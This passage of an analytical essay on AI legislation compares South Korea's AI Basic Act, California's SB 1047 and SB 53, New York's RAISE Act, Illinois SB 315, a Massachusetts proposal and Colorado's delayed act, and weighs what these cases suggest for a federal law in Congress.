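Lawmakers accepted weak penalties in exchange for near-unanimous support. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year after the law took effect in January 2026.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature tried to enact a much stronger AI law before the current one. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the support of AI safety groups. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and they could have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe.

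OpenAI, Meta, Google, many investors and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. The actors' union urged Governor Newsom to sign it. No AI accident had occurred that would have made a veto embarrassing, and Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it judged models by their size and ignored how risky their uses were.

Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise him. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener wrote these into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement, audits and special liability that had been in SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds the same shift from liability to transparency in other states' bills and attributes it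 partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the remaining opposition was much milder. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives a likely reason: much of the law requires the big companies to do what they already say they do voluntarily.

### New York, Illinois and Massachusetts

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, with lower fines and without the ban. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). It still goes beyond California's law by requiring developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creating a state office dedicated to overseeing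 frontier models.

Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. An independent third party must check each year that a frontier developer follows its own safety framework. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected that nobody yet had the means to do such audits credibly. That was a fair objection in 2026, but auditors are unlikely to develop the means before developers are required to hire them.

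In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look deliberately coordinated. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks.

Massachusetts may test the limits of that consensus. In July 2026 its Senate passed an economic development bill under which outside evaluators would examine leading models for catastrophic risks at least every 120 days and publish their findings, which the state couldn't use to halt development. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the measure the country's strongest AI legislation. OpenAI warned that the evaluations would delay models useful for cyber defence, and asked states to copy Illinois. Its policy head, Donnie Fowler, compared Illinois's audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts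 plan to taking the engine apart every few months. As of late August, the House and Governor Maura Healey had not yet agreed to the provision.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but two years later it was promoting a state law with compulsory audits as the model for others. A company's view of a law evidently depends on the alternative it expects.

### Colorado's postponed law

Colorado's 2024 act resembles the EU act's rules for high-risk systems. It requires reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. State senator Robert Rodriguez wrote it alongside legislators from other states, and no particular incident prompted it. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 while asking for changes.

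Technology companies and other businesses spent the next two years trying to get them. Legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. The news digest *AI state legislation* reports that a federal magistrate judge temporarily blocked the law on 27 April. By July the listed start date was January 2027. According to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), the White House had attacked both this law and New York's as "woke", and the free-market R Street Institute put both in its "AI Terrible Ten".

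### The laws against the four tests

| Law | Binding | Across sectors | Covers frontier developers | A public body can inspect, order changes and punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, for very large models | On paper; the fines are tiny |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Can punish, but not order changes to a model |
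| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; has an oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly; private auditors inspect |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Once it starts | Yes, for important decisions | Only if their systems make such decisions | Partly; the Attorney General can sue |
| Massachusetts proposal | Not yet law | Yes | Yes | Partly; evaluators inspect, but the state can't stop a model |

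Only the EU's law clearly passes all four, and it has done so for about four months.

### Whether a mandate and a draft are enough

The European and Korean laws suggest that a broad law can pass without a disaster if some institution has both the authority to propose it and a text to work from. Mass concern wasn't necessary either, since these laws passed while AI ranked low among voters' priorities, as it still did in the United States when Illinois acted.

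But some AI bills have failed even with a mandate and a draft. Canada's government introduced a broad AI bill in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and it died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. SB 1047 failed despite having a determined sponsor, a finished text and a majority in both chambers. The closest comparison is between Colorado and Connecticut, which both had Democratic governors and whose legislators worked on similar bills in spring 2024. Colorado's Jared Polis signed his state's bill with misgivings, while Connecticut's Ned Lamont threatened a veto and his state's bill never got a vote in the House.

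The successes often differ from these failures because one person or a few governments consented. Newsom, Hochul and the three EU governments each did so after the text had been weakened. An accident might have made it harder for them to refuse, as the *Exxon Valdez* spill did for opponents of oil-spill liability. In that case, an accident could matter more for how strong a law is than for whether one passes.

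### Why some laws held and others slipped

The evidence is mixed on whether a law without lasting organised support is easy to weaken. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules were both weakened or delayed before they took effect, which fits the idea, but the high-risk rules had the support of unions, consumer groups and civil-rights organisations. SB 53 took effect on schedule even though it had no mass membership behind it and was, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, a "top target in Washington". Enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose models also began on schedule, although their most active defenders are small specialist groups.

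The number of businesses a law burdens explains this pattern better. Colorado's act and the high-risk rules apply to employers, banks, hospitals and schools, which exist in every legislator's district, while frontier rules apply to a handful of companies, some of which support them. SB 53 also requires little, so opponents had less to gain by fighting it.

The wait before a law takes effect may also matter. Opponents had three months between the signing of SB 53 and its start date, and more than 20 months in Colorado. A longer wait gives a legislature more time to back down, though the EU's frontier rules survived a two-year wait, and complicated laws need longer preparation.

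Organised support could still decide what happens to state laws. Opponents can fight these laws in court as well as in the legislatures, and defending a law against them for years takes money and staff. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), two lawyers at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that bills like California's and New York's burden the national market so heavily that they may violate the Constitution.

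### How far the cases transfer to Congress

The evidence is weaker than the table's seven rows suggest. New York copied much of its final text from California, and Illinois built on both, so the three are closer to one case than to three. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in all five states, so these laws are little evidence of what could be enacted federally, where a bill must get past Republican senators and a Republican president.

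The EU has no president with a veto, and its Commission keeps a proposal pending for years while governments change. In the US Congress, unpassed bills lapse every two years, and a bill's sponsor may lose the next election. South Korea resembled the US more closely in one respect, because the opposition controlled the assembly when the law passed. It reached agreement by writing a law that promoted the industry and imposed only light penalties.

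All these laws also took shape before AI became a prominent political issue in the autumn of 2026. Officials and specialists did most of the work, and companies won many of their concessions while few voters were paying attention. Far more people will be following the negotiations in Congress in 2027, and none of these cases shows whether that attention makes a president more willing to sign a law or only makes both sides less willing to concede.
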